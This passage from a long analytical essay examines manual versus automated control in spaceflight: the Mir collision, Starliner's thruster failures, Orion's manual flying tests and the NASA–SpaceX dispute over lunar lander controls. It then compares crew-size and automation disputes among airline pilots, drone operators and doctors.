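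Russian officials disagreed about who was to blame. Ryumin (1997), speaking for Energia, the company that ran Mir, said in *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS 86 FRR* that the main causes were the commander's late braking and failure to stop the ship's sideways drift. Ryumin, who had been in the crew of Soyuz 25 when it failed to dock in 1977, also admitted that Energia had relied too much on good simulator results and had wrongly agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. A Russian commission blamed overwork and poor training rather than Tsibliyev or mission control, according to The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says*. The Independent reported that Tsibliyev told reporters he had docked by hand only because his monitors for automatic docking were faulty, but the other accounts, including Energia's, describe a planned experiment.

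Ryumin was right that Tsibliyev braked too late, but the cargo ship was already moving too fast when Tsibliyev took over, and his employers had removed the instrument that would have shown him this. Simulations after the crash offer some support for Tsibliyev, because several cosmonauts who tried a similar approach missed the port or hit the station. The simulations are imperfect evidence, though, because many of them made the ship harder to steer than it really was.

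The crew then saved the station by sealing off Spektr, the leaking module. They knew which module was leaking because Alexander Lazutkin, the flight engineer, had seen the impact through a window. The falling pressure would have forced them to leave in about 28 minutes. They cut and disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed it in about 11 minutes.

Kurs would probably have docked the ship, but ground controllers had switched it off, partly because of its price. Tsibliyev did not choose to override it, so the collision is not a clear example of a pilot spoiling a flight that the machine would have completed.

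### Dragon and Starliner

After the last shuttle flight in 2011, NASA paid SpaceX and Boeing to develop spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. Both companies made automatic flight the normal mode and kept manual control as a backup.

Crews on SpaceX's Dragon have had little need to intervene. On its first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, Doug Hurley steered it by hand through a touchscreen in two planned tests, one of them near the station, then let the computer dock. Docking has since become routine. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by NASA's inspector general, counts 12 completed crewed missions since the agency certified Dragon in 2020.

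On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, the mission clock was wrong, so the guidance software could not time an engine burn correctly. The spacecraft wasted propellant and entered the wrong orbit. A crew might have noticed the error and fired the engines by hand, so this is a plausible case of an automatic system that needed a pilot. In 2022 a second uncrewed Starliner reached the station despite losing three thrusters.

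Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Starliner's third test in June 2024 and practised for emergencies on launch day. Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024) describes how they worked out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars, as they would have to if all three flight computers were off. They also changed its speed by hand and pointed it for re-entry.

The next day, as Starliner approached the station, its fault-detection software shut off five thrusters. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes NASA's investigators as finding that the spacecraft could no longer move forward, and so could not dock, until some of the thrusters were working again. It also had less control over pitch and yaw. Wilmore manually kept the spacecraft about 200 metres from the station while ground teams test-fired the thrusters. NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner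 Docks to Station* says the test firings restored four of the five, and Starliner then docked automatically.

In an interview for the USS Constitution Museum's *Episode 1 USSC Nasa Astronaut Sunita L Suni Williams*, Williams said that Wilmore had his hands on the controls, so she watched the system displays, kept the procedures open and talked him through what to do. She knew at once that they had not trained for this fault, so they first worked out what they had lost and left the cause for later.

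Crew and ground share the credit for this rescue. Wilmore kept the spacecraft where it was, but he could not have docked it without the thrusters that the ground recovered. People also had to reverse an action taken by the protective software. NASA's administrator, Isaacman (2026), praised the controllers and crew in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*, and said that they had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules. The investigators agreed with the decision to dock, because backing away could have made the thruster problems worse.

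The investigators also considered whether manual flying had helped cause the failures. This was plausible because each small correction fires a thruster, and frequent firing heats it. Boeing had included the manual flying when it reproduced the flight's firing sequence on the ground. *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (Boeing, 2024) reports more than 1,000 pulses in that test. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the investigators' conclusion that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns. The most probable causes were propellant turning to vapour, a bulging Teflon part that restricted the flow, and the demands of the guidance system's own firing commands.

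Wilmore praised Starliner's handling. Test pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from one, the best, to ten. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), he said he had never given a one but "was tempted". Boeing had an interest in publishing this, but his praise need not contradict the investigation, because a handling rating describes how well a spacecraft responds to the pilot. A spacecraft can respond very well while its thrusters are close to failing.

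NASA eventually decided to bring Starliner back empty, and its crew waited to return on a Dragon. Starliner left the station in September 2024 and landed automatically. The Space Review reported that engineers had disabled the software that switched off faulty thrusters, and that two thrusters ran hotter than expected but kept working. Another thruster, on the crew capsule, failed on the way down. According to the investigators, only one other thruster could still control the capsule in that direction, and if it had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. Although the automatic return succeeded, the thruster failure supports the decision to keep the astronauts off the flight.

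Isaacman wrote that the most troubling failure was "decision making and leadership", not hardware. NASA had known too little about a spacecraft it bought largely as a service, Boeing had let thrusters operate outside their tested limits, and NASA's wish for two crew suppliers had influenced discussions of risk. The investigators also found that overlapping roles at NASA and Boeing made it unclear who had authority to decide. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NASA was planning another uncrewed test for December or January. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

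### Flying Orion by hand

Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the first crew to go there since 1972. Their spacecraft, Orion, flies itself most of the time. But later crews will have to dock with a lunar lander, so NASA wanted to know how well Orion handled when flown by hand.

A few hours after launch on 1 April, Orion separated from the rocket's upper stage, turned round automatically and stopped about 300 feet away. Victor Glover, the pilot, then used hand controllers to approach a docking target on the stage. He stopped at about 30 feet to make fine movements, backed off and repeated the exercise with a second target on the stage's side. The test lasted about 70 minutes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. It ended with an automatic burn that moved Orion away from the stage.

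Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) quotes Glover as calling the spacecraft "very precise". He said that pitch and yaw responded quickly but that roll was "very, very slow". After the mission he told reporters that Orion "flew better than the sim in all areas", according to Aerospace America. The simulator was therefore not quite right, though this was a better kind of error than that of the Soviet simulators, which had left crews unprepared for what they saw through the periscope.

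Glover's comment that Orion responded almost at once is useful because more computing power seems to be making manual control slower, a problem that Osborn-Hoff and colleagues described in 2022. A pilot's command now passes through many layers of electronics and software before it reaches a thruster, and the delay has caused a handling problem in at least one modern spacecraft. Spacecraft designers have little to guide them beyond an American military standard for aeroplanes, which allows a delay of only a tenth of a second for the best handling grade.

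Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took their turns flying Orion on 4 April. They flew for 41 minutes and tried two thruster modes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. Controllers dropped a further session on 8 April because it could have interfered with a propulsion system test, Scientific American reports. The results are good evidence that a well-prepared crew can steer a fully working Orion close to another object. However, the crew did not dock, and they did not have to take over from a failing computer or fly with missing thrusters.

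### What such a record can show

These cases show that people can still rescue a spacecraft, and that they do it best with working controls, good information and help from the ground. They don't show how often a pilot is needed, because routine successes get less attention. Skylab and the Mir collision led to investigations and books, but a trouble-free automated Dragon docking leaves no incident to investigate. A list of interventions will therefore contain mostly automation failures and make automation look worse than it is. A list of accidents under manual control makes manual control look worse than it is, because it leaves out the 133 shuttle landings.

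Flights without a failure are evidence that the automation is reliable, but it takes many of them to show this. If Dragon's automation had a 22 per cent chance of failing on each mission, it would still complete twelve in a row without a failure about one time in 20. In the invented example used for Mercury, a pilot made the capsule safer only if the automatic system failed on more than 2.4 per cent of flights. To be 95 per cent confident that a system failed less often than that, engineers would need about 120 flights in a row without a failure. Uncrewed flights are especially informative, because nobody on board can hide a fault by correcting it.

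Organisations also decide what goes into the record. NASA took 21 months to classify Starliner's test as a serious mishap, according to its inspector general. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare one earlier. During those months, a count of official mishaps would have left out the most serious loss of control on an American crewed spacecraft in years.

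Past rescues are also a doubtful guide to future ones, because manual skill fades without practice. Better automation makes failures rarer, but it can also make pilots worse at dealing with them. Suppose the pilot in the Mercury example gets rusty and rescues 50 per cent of failing flights instead of 80, and spoils 4 per cent of good ones instead of 2. The automatic system would then have to fail on more than 7.4 per cent of flights for him to make the spacecraft safer.

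Shuttle commanders kept their skill through constant practice on the ground, which crews months into a space station stay cannot do. *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS* (Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes one alternative, in which cosmonauts practised manual docking on a simulator in orbit while researchers assessed how reliable they were likely to be. This training lets researchers measure skill without waiting for an emergency, but only on problems that someone thought to simulate.

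## Why do NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual control of a Moon lander?

NASA plans to return astronauts to the Moon's surface in 2028, in a lander that a private company will design, build and own. It hired SpaceX in 2021 and Blue Origin in 2023. SpaceX is adapting the upper stage of its Starship rocket, and Blue Origin is building a smaller lander called Blue Moon. In March 2026 NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published an audit of both contracts. *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* describes a disagreement between NASA and SpaceX over whether the company was meeting "the intent of the Agency's manual control requirement" (quoted in Tribou, *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*).

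### What the rule requires

Before a spacecraft carries astronauts, NASA has to certify that it is safe enough for people, a process called human rating. The rules for landers, set out in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), include a requirement that the crew be able to "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft".

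The rule depends on the difference between guidance, which works out where the vehicle should go, and flight control, which operates the engines and thrusters to take it there. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight control system directly, so that they can fly any path the vehicle is capable of. A builder does not meet the rule by "limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance function". NASA considers the most robust solution to be a separate flight control system that would still work if the main one failed.

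SpaceX won its contract three years before this version of the rules, so an earlier version may apply to it. But NASA based the lander rules on older ones for all its crewed spacecraft, which already defined manual control as the crew's ability to "bypass automation". NASA (2023) kept that definition when it moved the older rules into a new technical standard. The standard makes one exception, in NASA's *HR-51*, for the part of a launch from Earth when the rocket is still in the atmosphere and could break up if it strayed from its path. The lander rules also exempt a spacecraft hanging from parachutes. Neither exception applies to a Moon landing, because the Moon has no air and the lander comes down on its engines.

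The crew must also be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort, but only where switching to manual control would not itself cause a catastrophe. The lander must survive at least one accidental command, even after something else has failed. When everything works, it must handle well enough to earn one of the three best grades on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, which Butch Wilmore used for Starliner. NASA does not require the lander to have a control stick.

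NASA's main reason for the rule is that control of the flight path is "a fundamental element of crew survival". It also argues that crews often improve a system's performance, and that with complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". That difficulty is a strong reason to have some kind of backup, but the backup could be a second, simpler computer instead of the crew. Bayt gives no figures for how often a crew would save or endanger a lander.

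A builder that cannot meet the rule can ask for a waiver. The head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse it and is accountable for the risk. The agency's safety chief, chief engineer and chief medical officer, and the director of Johnson Space Center, or their delegates, must also agree. The directorate plans the landings, so its head is under pressure to keep to a schedule, and the other four can resist that pressure. NASA's associate administrator then grants the human rating for the whole system.

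### The audit and what followed

The dispute was getting worse when the auditors looked at it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes them as finding "a worsening trend" in NASA's own tracking of the risk. They warned that if NASA and SpaceX did not agree before the critical design review, when the design becomes largely fixed, the delay "may lock in automation as the only available landing method". The auditors thought SpaceX would then be more likely to ask for a waiver, because changing the design later could delay the landing.

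SpaceX had received a waiver before, for its Crew Dragon spacecraft. That waiver cannot have covered all manual flying, since Doug Hurley steered Dragon by touchscreen in 2020. The auditors noted that SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried people, and that Starship would have no comparable record at the Moon. They recommended that NASA study the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

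SpaceX's reasons are hard to establish. Ars Technica's *NASA and SpaceX disagree about manual controls for lunar lander* (2026) noted that NASA and both companies had said little about their work on the landers. Neither SpacePolicyOnline nor Tribou quotes anyone from SpaceX on manual control. The company may think its design already meets the rule, or it may think the rule requires the wrong thing.

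The earlier argument over Dragon gives a hint, though it is not evidence of what SpaceX thinks about Starship. The Silicon Graybeard's blog post *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's account of that argument. SpaceX wanted touchscreens with only a few flight commands, while NASA wanted something like joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut who then worked for SpaceX, helped arrange a compromise that let crews fly manually using the touchscreens.

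Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control. Tribou reports that nearly half of the changes requested at a design review in 2024 were also unfinished, and that the company's next major review had slipped to the summer of 2026. Its lander therefore can't yet serve as an example of how to meet the rule.

NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as open in May 2026. It is unclear whether NASA and SpaceX have settled it since. In October, NASA was waiting for tests to show which of the two landers was the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

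On 14 November, Starship returned from orbit and descended to its launch tower, where two mechanical arms caught it, as Greenwood reported in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (2026). The rocket's booster had come back the day before, but its engines stopped too early. Its guidance system detected that it was out of position for a catch and steered it towards the sea. These flights show that SpaceX's automation can make a precise powered descent and abort a bad one. But the tower stands at a known spot on prepared ground, and a Moon lander will have neither a tower nor a flat pad.

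### Would choosing a landing site be enough?

A crew might need to intervene because the ground is unsafe to land on, the guidance is wrong, or the flight control system has failed, and each problem calls for a different kind of control.

| What the crew can do | When it would help | Does it meet NASA's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing site and let the computer fly there | The automation works but the ground is unsafe | Not by itself |
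| Bypass the guidance and command the flight control system | The guidance is wrong | Yes, as the minimum |
| Fly with a separate control system | The main flight control system has failed | Yes, in its most robust form |

The best-known reason for taking manual control on the Moon is the rocky ground Apollo 11 encountered, and letting the crew choose a landing site would deal with that problem. But NASA's wording rules out site selection as the crew's only form of control, because they would depend on the guidance system to reach the site they chose.

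This distinction is sensible because if the guidance has the wrong position or speed, redirecting it to another spot does not help. In the mode that all six Apollo commanders used at the end of the descent, the computer worked the throttle, but the commander could steer without the automatic guidance, so it would probably meet the minimum. Bayt accepts that a person cannot work each propellant valve and can use a single throttle instead.

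But bypassing the guidance is useful only if the crew can tell that the guidance is wrong. If their display showed the same false altitude that the guidance was using, they could have full manual control and not know to use it. They need sources of information that do not share the fault, such as a window or a separate sensor. NASA requires that the crew have whatever displays, video, instruments or windows they need, and that the builder test them in a cockpit.

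### A 171-foot lander

The Apollo lunar module was 23 feet tall. Starship will stand 171 feet tall on the Moon and Blue Moon about 53. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026), the inspector general's auditors were concerned that Starship could keep moving after touchdown and tip over. NASA's limit for tilt after landing is 8 degrees, and some slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20. At 8 degrees, the top of Starship would be about 24 feet to one side of its base (171 × sin 8°), more than the height of an Apollo lander. Whether it would fall depends on the spread of its legs and the height of its centre of mass.

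The tilt limit makes it more important to choose the right spot, but it does not show that a person should fly the lander. David Scott steered by hand through blowing dust, and his Apollo lander came to rest tilted about 11 degrees, more than the new limit allows. A sensor that could measure slopes before the dust rose might have found a flatter place.

The crew's view will also differ between the two landers. *NASA'S Human Landing System* (Creech), a set of slides by NASA's lander programme manager, shows Starship's cabin at the top and Blue Moon's near the bottom. Starship lands tail first, so its body could block the crew's view of the ground directly below, and they would probably have to rely on cameras for the last part of the descent. Blue Moon's crew will be much closer to the ground, as were the Apollo commanders, who looked out of a window a few metres above the surface. The Apollo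 commanders' experience may therefore be more useful to Blue Origin than to SpaceX.

Starship's size could also affect how it handles. When a tall vehicle tilts to move sideways, a cabin far from its centre of mass swings sideways, which could make it harder for the pilot to judge where the whole vehicle is going. Flight control software can correct for much of this, but each layer of software can add delay. Osborn-Hoff and colleagues expected landing on engine thrust to be among the tasks in which pilots can tolerate the least delay. They had only the Apollo lander to study, and called for simulator tests in which qualified pilots try different amounts of delay. Osborn-Hoff worked for Blue Origin when NASA published this advice, although most of the research dates from his earlier years at NASA.

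A crew also needs time to notice a fault, decide what to do and take over. NASA's rules allow for this by requiring an override only where the change of control is safe. Scott's solution was to take control before anything went wrong, which saves time but gives the pilot more chances to spoil a good landing.

NASA needs to know when a crew would take over a landing as well as whether they could. Its threshold for losing the crew during lunar operations is about one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. The other rates here are invented for illustration. Suppose an automatic landing failed 2.5 per cent of the time, and the pilot, as in the original Mercury example, rescued 80 per cent of failing landings and spoiled 2 per cent of good ones. He would cut the risk only to 2.45 per cent. If he left the automation alone unless he saw a fault, he might spoil just 0.2 per cent of good landings, and the risk would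 fall to about 0.7 per cent. But waiting could also leave him too little time. If he then rescued only 30 per cent of failing landings, the risk would be about 1.9 per cent.

### Who pays, and who answers for the crew?

Mercury's astronauts were NASA employees who could argue with NASA's engineers and its contractor, McDonnell. SpaceX is more independent than McDonnell was, because NASA pays it a fixed price and the company is funding most of Starship itself. *The Mars Tax*, an opinion piece in The Space Review critical of Starship, puts NASA's contract at $2.9 billion and the project's total cost so far at more than $15 billion. By those figures, NASA is paying for less than a fifth of a vehicle that SpaceX mainly wants for Mars.

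Because the contract has a fixed price, the meaning of the rule also affects who pays for any changes. If SpaceX's design does not meet the contract, the company would normally have to correct it at its own expense, but it could expect extra payment if NASA is asking for more than the contract requires. Each side therefore has a financial reason to prefer its own reading, even if both are sincere about safety.

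The inspector general thought the contracts had otherwise worked well. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent. But NASA's safety advisers thought the agency had used fixed prices too early in development, which blurred responsibilities and weakened its technical oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

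NASA remains responsible for the crew's safety whatever the contract says about the design. It can refuse to certify Starship, but doing so late in the programme could prevent a landing in 2028. NASA could threaten to use Blue Origin's lander, Blue Moon, instead, but that would give it little leverage if Blue Moon were further behind than Starship.

The astronauts' influence is harder to see. Their office is part of Johnson Space Center, whose director must agree to any waiver, but the office's own signature is not required. Astronauts can also influence a design by testing it, since NASA requires builders to report what they learned from trials with people at the controls. SpacePolicyOnline and Tribou describe a dispute between NASA and SpaceX and do not attribute NASA's position to the astronauts. The rule now gives NASA's engineers and safety officials a reason to ask for manual control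 whether or not astronauts press for it.

The argument also relies heavily on Apollo. According to The Space Review, the auditors said that crews had to use backup manual controls on all six landings. This overstates the case for manual control, because steering by hand was a planned mode and most of the commanders may not have needed to do it.

The rule has long been contentious. In a history of human rating, Orr and colleagues listed manual control, escape systems and fault tolerance among the few requirements that "always generate the most consternation".

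### How to test the rule

NASA could find out how much the rule reduces risk by running the same simulated landings with and without crew control. Crews should use the real displays with realistic delays, and face bad terrain, false sensor readings and failed thrusters. The simulations should also include landings where nothing goes wrong, to show how often crews intervene unnecessarily.

The rule would be justified if crews who could bypass the guidance survived clearly more often than crews who could only choose a landing site or abort. It would look more like an inherited custom if the extra control made no difference, or if faults that disabled the guidance usually disabled the manual controls too. A bypass might be valuable in Blue Moon, whose cabin is near the ground, but do little for a crew watching camera images at the top of Starship.

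Test flights can't settle the question alone. SpaceX has to land one Starship on the Moon without a crew first, but a single success would be weak evidence that the automation fails less than once in 40 landings. The uncrewed lander will lack life support, so it will weigh less than the one that carries people and may respond differently to its controls. SpaceX must show that the lander can lift off again, but not that it can reach orbit, so the flight won't fully test an automatic escape to orbit, the main alternative to a manual landing.

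Crews will also need practice. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or equipment to train on its controls, according to The Space Review. The Artemis III crew are due to meet one or both landers in Earth orbit in 2027. They are due to enter Blue Origin's lander, but jatan.space, a space news site, reports that they will not enter the Starship prototype because it will have no life support.

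Chinese astronauts are practising in a simulator for their country's lander, Lanyue, where they can override an automatic touchdown, according to jatan.space's *moon monday issue 276*. China's choice gives some support to NASA's view, since Chinese engineers do not have to follow NASA's rules. But Lanyue is a small lander much like Apollo's, and its designers may have followed Apollo's example.

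## Do other professions bargain over automation in the same way?

The dispute over SpaceX's lander is between a company and an agency, and the astronauts' part in it is hard to see. Airline pilots, military officers, doctors and drivers have argued more openly about machines taking over their work. Most of them say, as the Mercury astronauts did, that a person in control makes the system safer. They also stand to lose jobs, status or legal protection.

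| Dispute | Who claims the task | Safety evidence | What else is at stake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third crew member in airliners | Pilots and flight engineers | Accident and incident records | Jobs, airlines' costs | Regulators, arbitrators, a presidential panel |
| One pilot during cruise | Pilots' unions | Simulator experiments | Jobs, rest, long-haul costs | Aviation regulators |
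| Landing military drones | Air Force officers, Army enlisted operators | Accident rates | Rank and recognition | Each service for itself |
| Medical AI acting alone | Doctors | Agreement between AI and doctors | Income, liability | Lawmakers and health regulators |
| Driverless trucks and taxis | Drivers' unions | Crash rates | Jobs, labour costs | Legislatures, governors, vehicle regulators |

### Three people in the cockpit, or two?

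In 1931 most American airliners flew with one pilot. As aircraft grew larger, so did their crews, and by the late 1940s some included a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and fuel. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes the arguments that followed. At federal hearings in 1947, pilots and flight engineers asked for a third crew member. The manufacturers objected, except for Lockheed, whose Constellation already had a flight engineer's position. The only airlines in favour were Eastern and TWA, which had committed to the Constellation. In 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

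Pilots and flight engineers then fought over the third cockpit seat. In 1961 a federal board gave it to the pilots at one airline, which set off labour disputes at other airlines. The fight was purely about jurisdiction, because both groups wanted the seat filled and disagreed only about who should fill it.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule and began to judge new designs by the crew's workload. It certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but the pilots wanted three, and arbitrators settled the matter airline by airline. United's 737s flew with three, while Aloha's flew with two because Aloha had light traffic and fair weather. At Wien, pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company removed the third crew member, and a presidential board did not get both sides to accept two until 1979. Crew size on the same type of aircraft therefore depended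 partly on the airline's labour contract, although the arbitrators did give safety reasons. The main pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, according to which Boeing itself required a crew of three on the first 737s, partly because of union policy.

The argument peaked over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the FAA certified for a two-person crew in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the government averted a walkout by agreeing with the union to hold a review. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed three people to the review panel: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. Drinkwater and Leaf had both been test pilots.

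ALPA and the flight engineers argued that a two-person crew could be overloaded, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that a third person keeping watch helped prevent collisions. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that automation had removed the need for a third person, who might get bored and distract the other two.

The panel examined 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

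| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Three-person crews had more crew-related accidents per departure than two-person crews, but fewer per hour. These figures imply that their flights averaged about 1.8 hours, against 0.9 for two-person crews, so counting by the hour made the larger crews look safer. Departures are the better measure because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which probably had little to do with the number of people in the cockpit.

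Each side found statistics that suited it. Boeing concluded that smaller crews had a better safety record. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents, but then put turboprops, which also had more accidents, in its own two-person group.

Voluntary reports from crews gave the union some support. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near-collisions in which someone saw the other aircraft in time to act, the third crew member had seen it first in 37 per cent of cases, slightly more than an equal share. But three-person crews also reported more near-collisions per departure.

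The panel concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It judged two-person crews "at least as safe" as three-person crews because their safety records were statistically indistinguishable. This does not prove they were equally safe, and the three-person crews mostly flew different aircraft on longer routes. But the two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures, and a large safety disadvantage would probably have shown up in that many flights.

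McLucas and colleagues rejected both the claim that the union cared only about jobs and the claim that the manufacturers cared only about profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. Habit could therefore influence a pilot's honest judgment about safety.

### Should one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

ALPA now defends the two-person crew that it opposed in 1981. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Airbus presents the idea as a way for pilots to organise their rest better. It could also save money on long flights, which carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbus was studying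 whether two pilots could safely do the work of three.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, written for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the plan using a survey, industry interviews, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the procedure they studied, one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes at a time.

One of the researchers' main worries was the loss of cross-checking. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back. A second pilot can also notice when the first is ill, which took 90 seconds on average in an earlier simulation. The sensors that the researchers reviewed were worse than a colleague at noticing subtle problems.

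Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a crew of two, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The test procedure barred the resting pilot from helping with any decision for the first 15 minutes, but most crews found this hard to obey. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots need to do about every two hours.

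Not every result counted against the plan. Crews whose rest period had just ended early handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some systems for supporting a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how much those systems would help. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the plan is dangerous.

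EASA accepted this conclusion for current cockpits. It now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, and try it on flights with two pilots. It has moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Testing automation this way is cautious, but the second pilot may correct faults before anyone records them.

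The evidence was inconclusive in both disputes, and each time the authorities kept the two-person crew they had already approved. In 1981 this hurt the pilots' union, ALPA, which could not show that a third person made flying safer. Now it helps ALPA, because manufacturers have to show that one pilot is as safe as two. The union's change of position may be consistent, since removing the second pilot removes the only other person who can check a decision or take over.

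ALPA gives its own campaign much of the credit for the delay. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for the union, reports that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews. The union's president, Jason Ambrosi, said that "sustained advocacy" had stalled the plan. Lobbying may have helped, but the technical problems the researchers found would also explain EASA's caution.

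Both sides use fatigue as an argument. ALPA replied to Airbus that countries with tired pilots need better rest rules, not fewer pilots. *Survey* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association had experienced "microsleeps". Airbus could cite that figure to argue for letting one pilot sleep properly, while the unions could cite it to argue against leaving the other pilot alone. The association opposes single-pilot flying, and its figures are self-reported.

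The argument about money is less clear than either side suggests. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign. In the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, a flight attendants' leader, called the plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". But Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. The unions also openly argue that jobs are at stake. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF warns that automation will spread from the cockpit to cabin crews, ground staff and control towers, a broader version of Slayton's fear that pilots would become obsolete.

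In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft.

### Who should land a military drone?

The US Air Force and Army made opposite choices about closely related drones. General Atomics built the Predator and Reaper for the Air Force, and developed the Army's Gray Eagle from the Predator. For years Air Force officers flew the Predator and Reaper with a stick and throttle, often from bases in the United States. The satellite link delayed their commands too much for a safe landing, so a second crew near the runway landed the aircraft by hand. Enlisted soldiers operated the Gray Eagle, which landed automatically.

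Neither service had to convince the other, because each trains its own operators and sets its own requirements. Pilots also largely lead the Air Force, which preferred the term "remotely piloted aircraft" to "drone" or "unmanned aircraft" and so kept the word "pilot" in the name. The people who flew these aircraft still had trouble gaining recognition. In February 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal for drone and cyber operators that would have ranked above the Bronze Star, but cancelled it two months later after veterans objected.

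The need to land by hand cannot fully explain why the Air Force wanted officers to fly its drones. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, took off and landed automatically, but the Air Force also reserved it for officers until 2016, when the service began training enlisted pilots. The Air Force later added automatic landing to the Reaper as well.

Overall accident rates would be a poor way to choose between the two approaches. The services usually count accidents per flight hour, as the airline unions sometimes did. An aircraft that flies long missions lands less often per hour, so its rate looks better even if each landing is just as risky. The Reaper is also larger and faster than the Gray Eagle, and the services used their drones for different missions. A fairer test would compare landing accidents per landing for similar aircraft in similar conditions.

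### Can medical AI act without a doctor?

Doctors have a stronger legal claim to their work than pilots do, because states license people to diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. In 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, adopted a policy on "augmented intelligence". It chose this term over "artificial intelligence" to stress that the technology should assist people, not replace them. The name suggests that a doctor should still be involved, but like the astronauts' preference for "spacecraft", it doesn't give anyone control over a particular decision.

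Lawmakers have moved both to expand and to limit AI's role in health care. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would have let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state and the Food and Drug Administration approved. That August, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care without a licensed professional.

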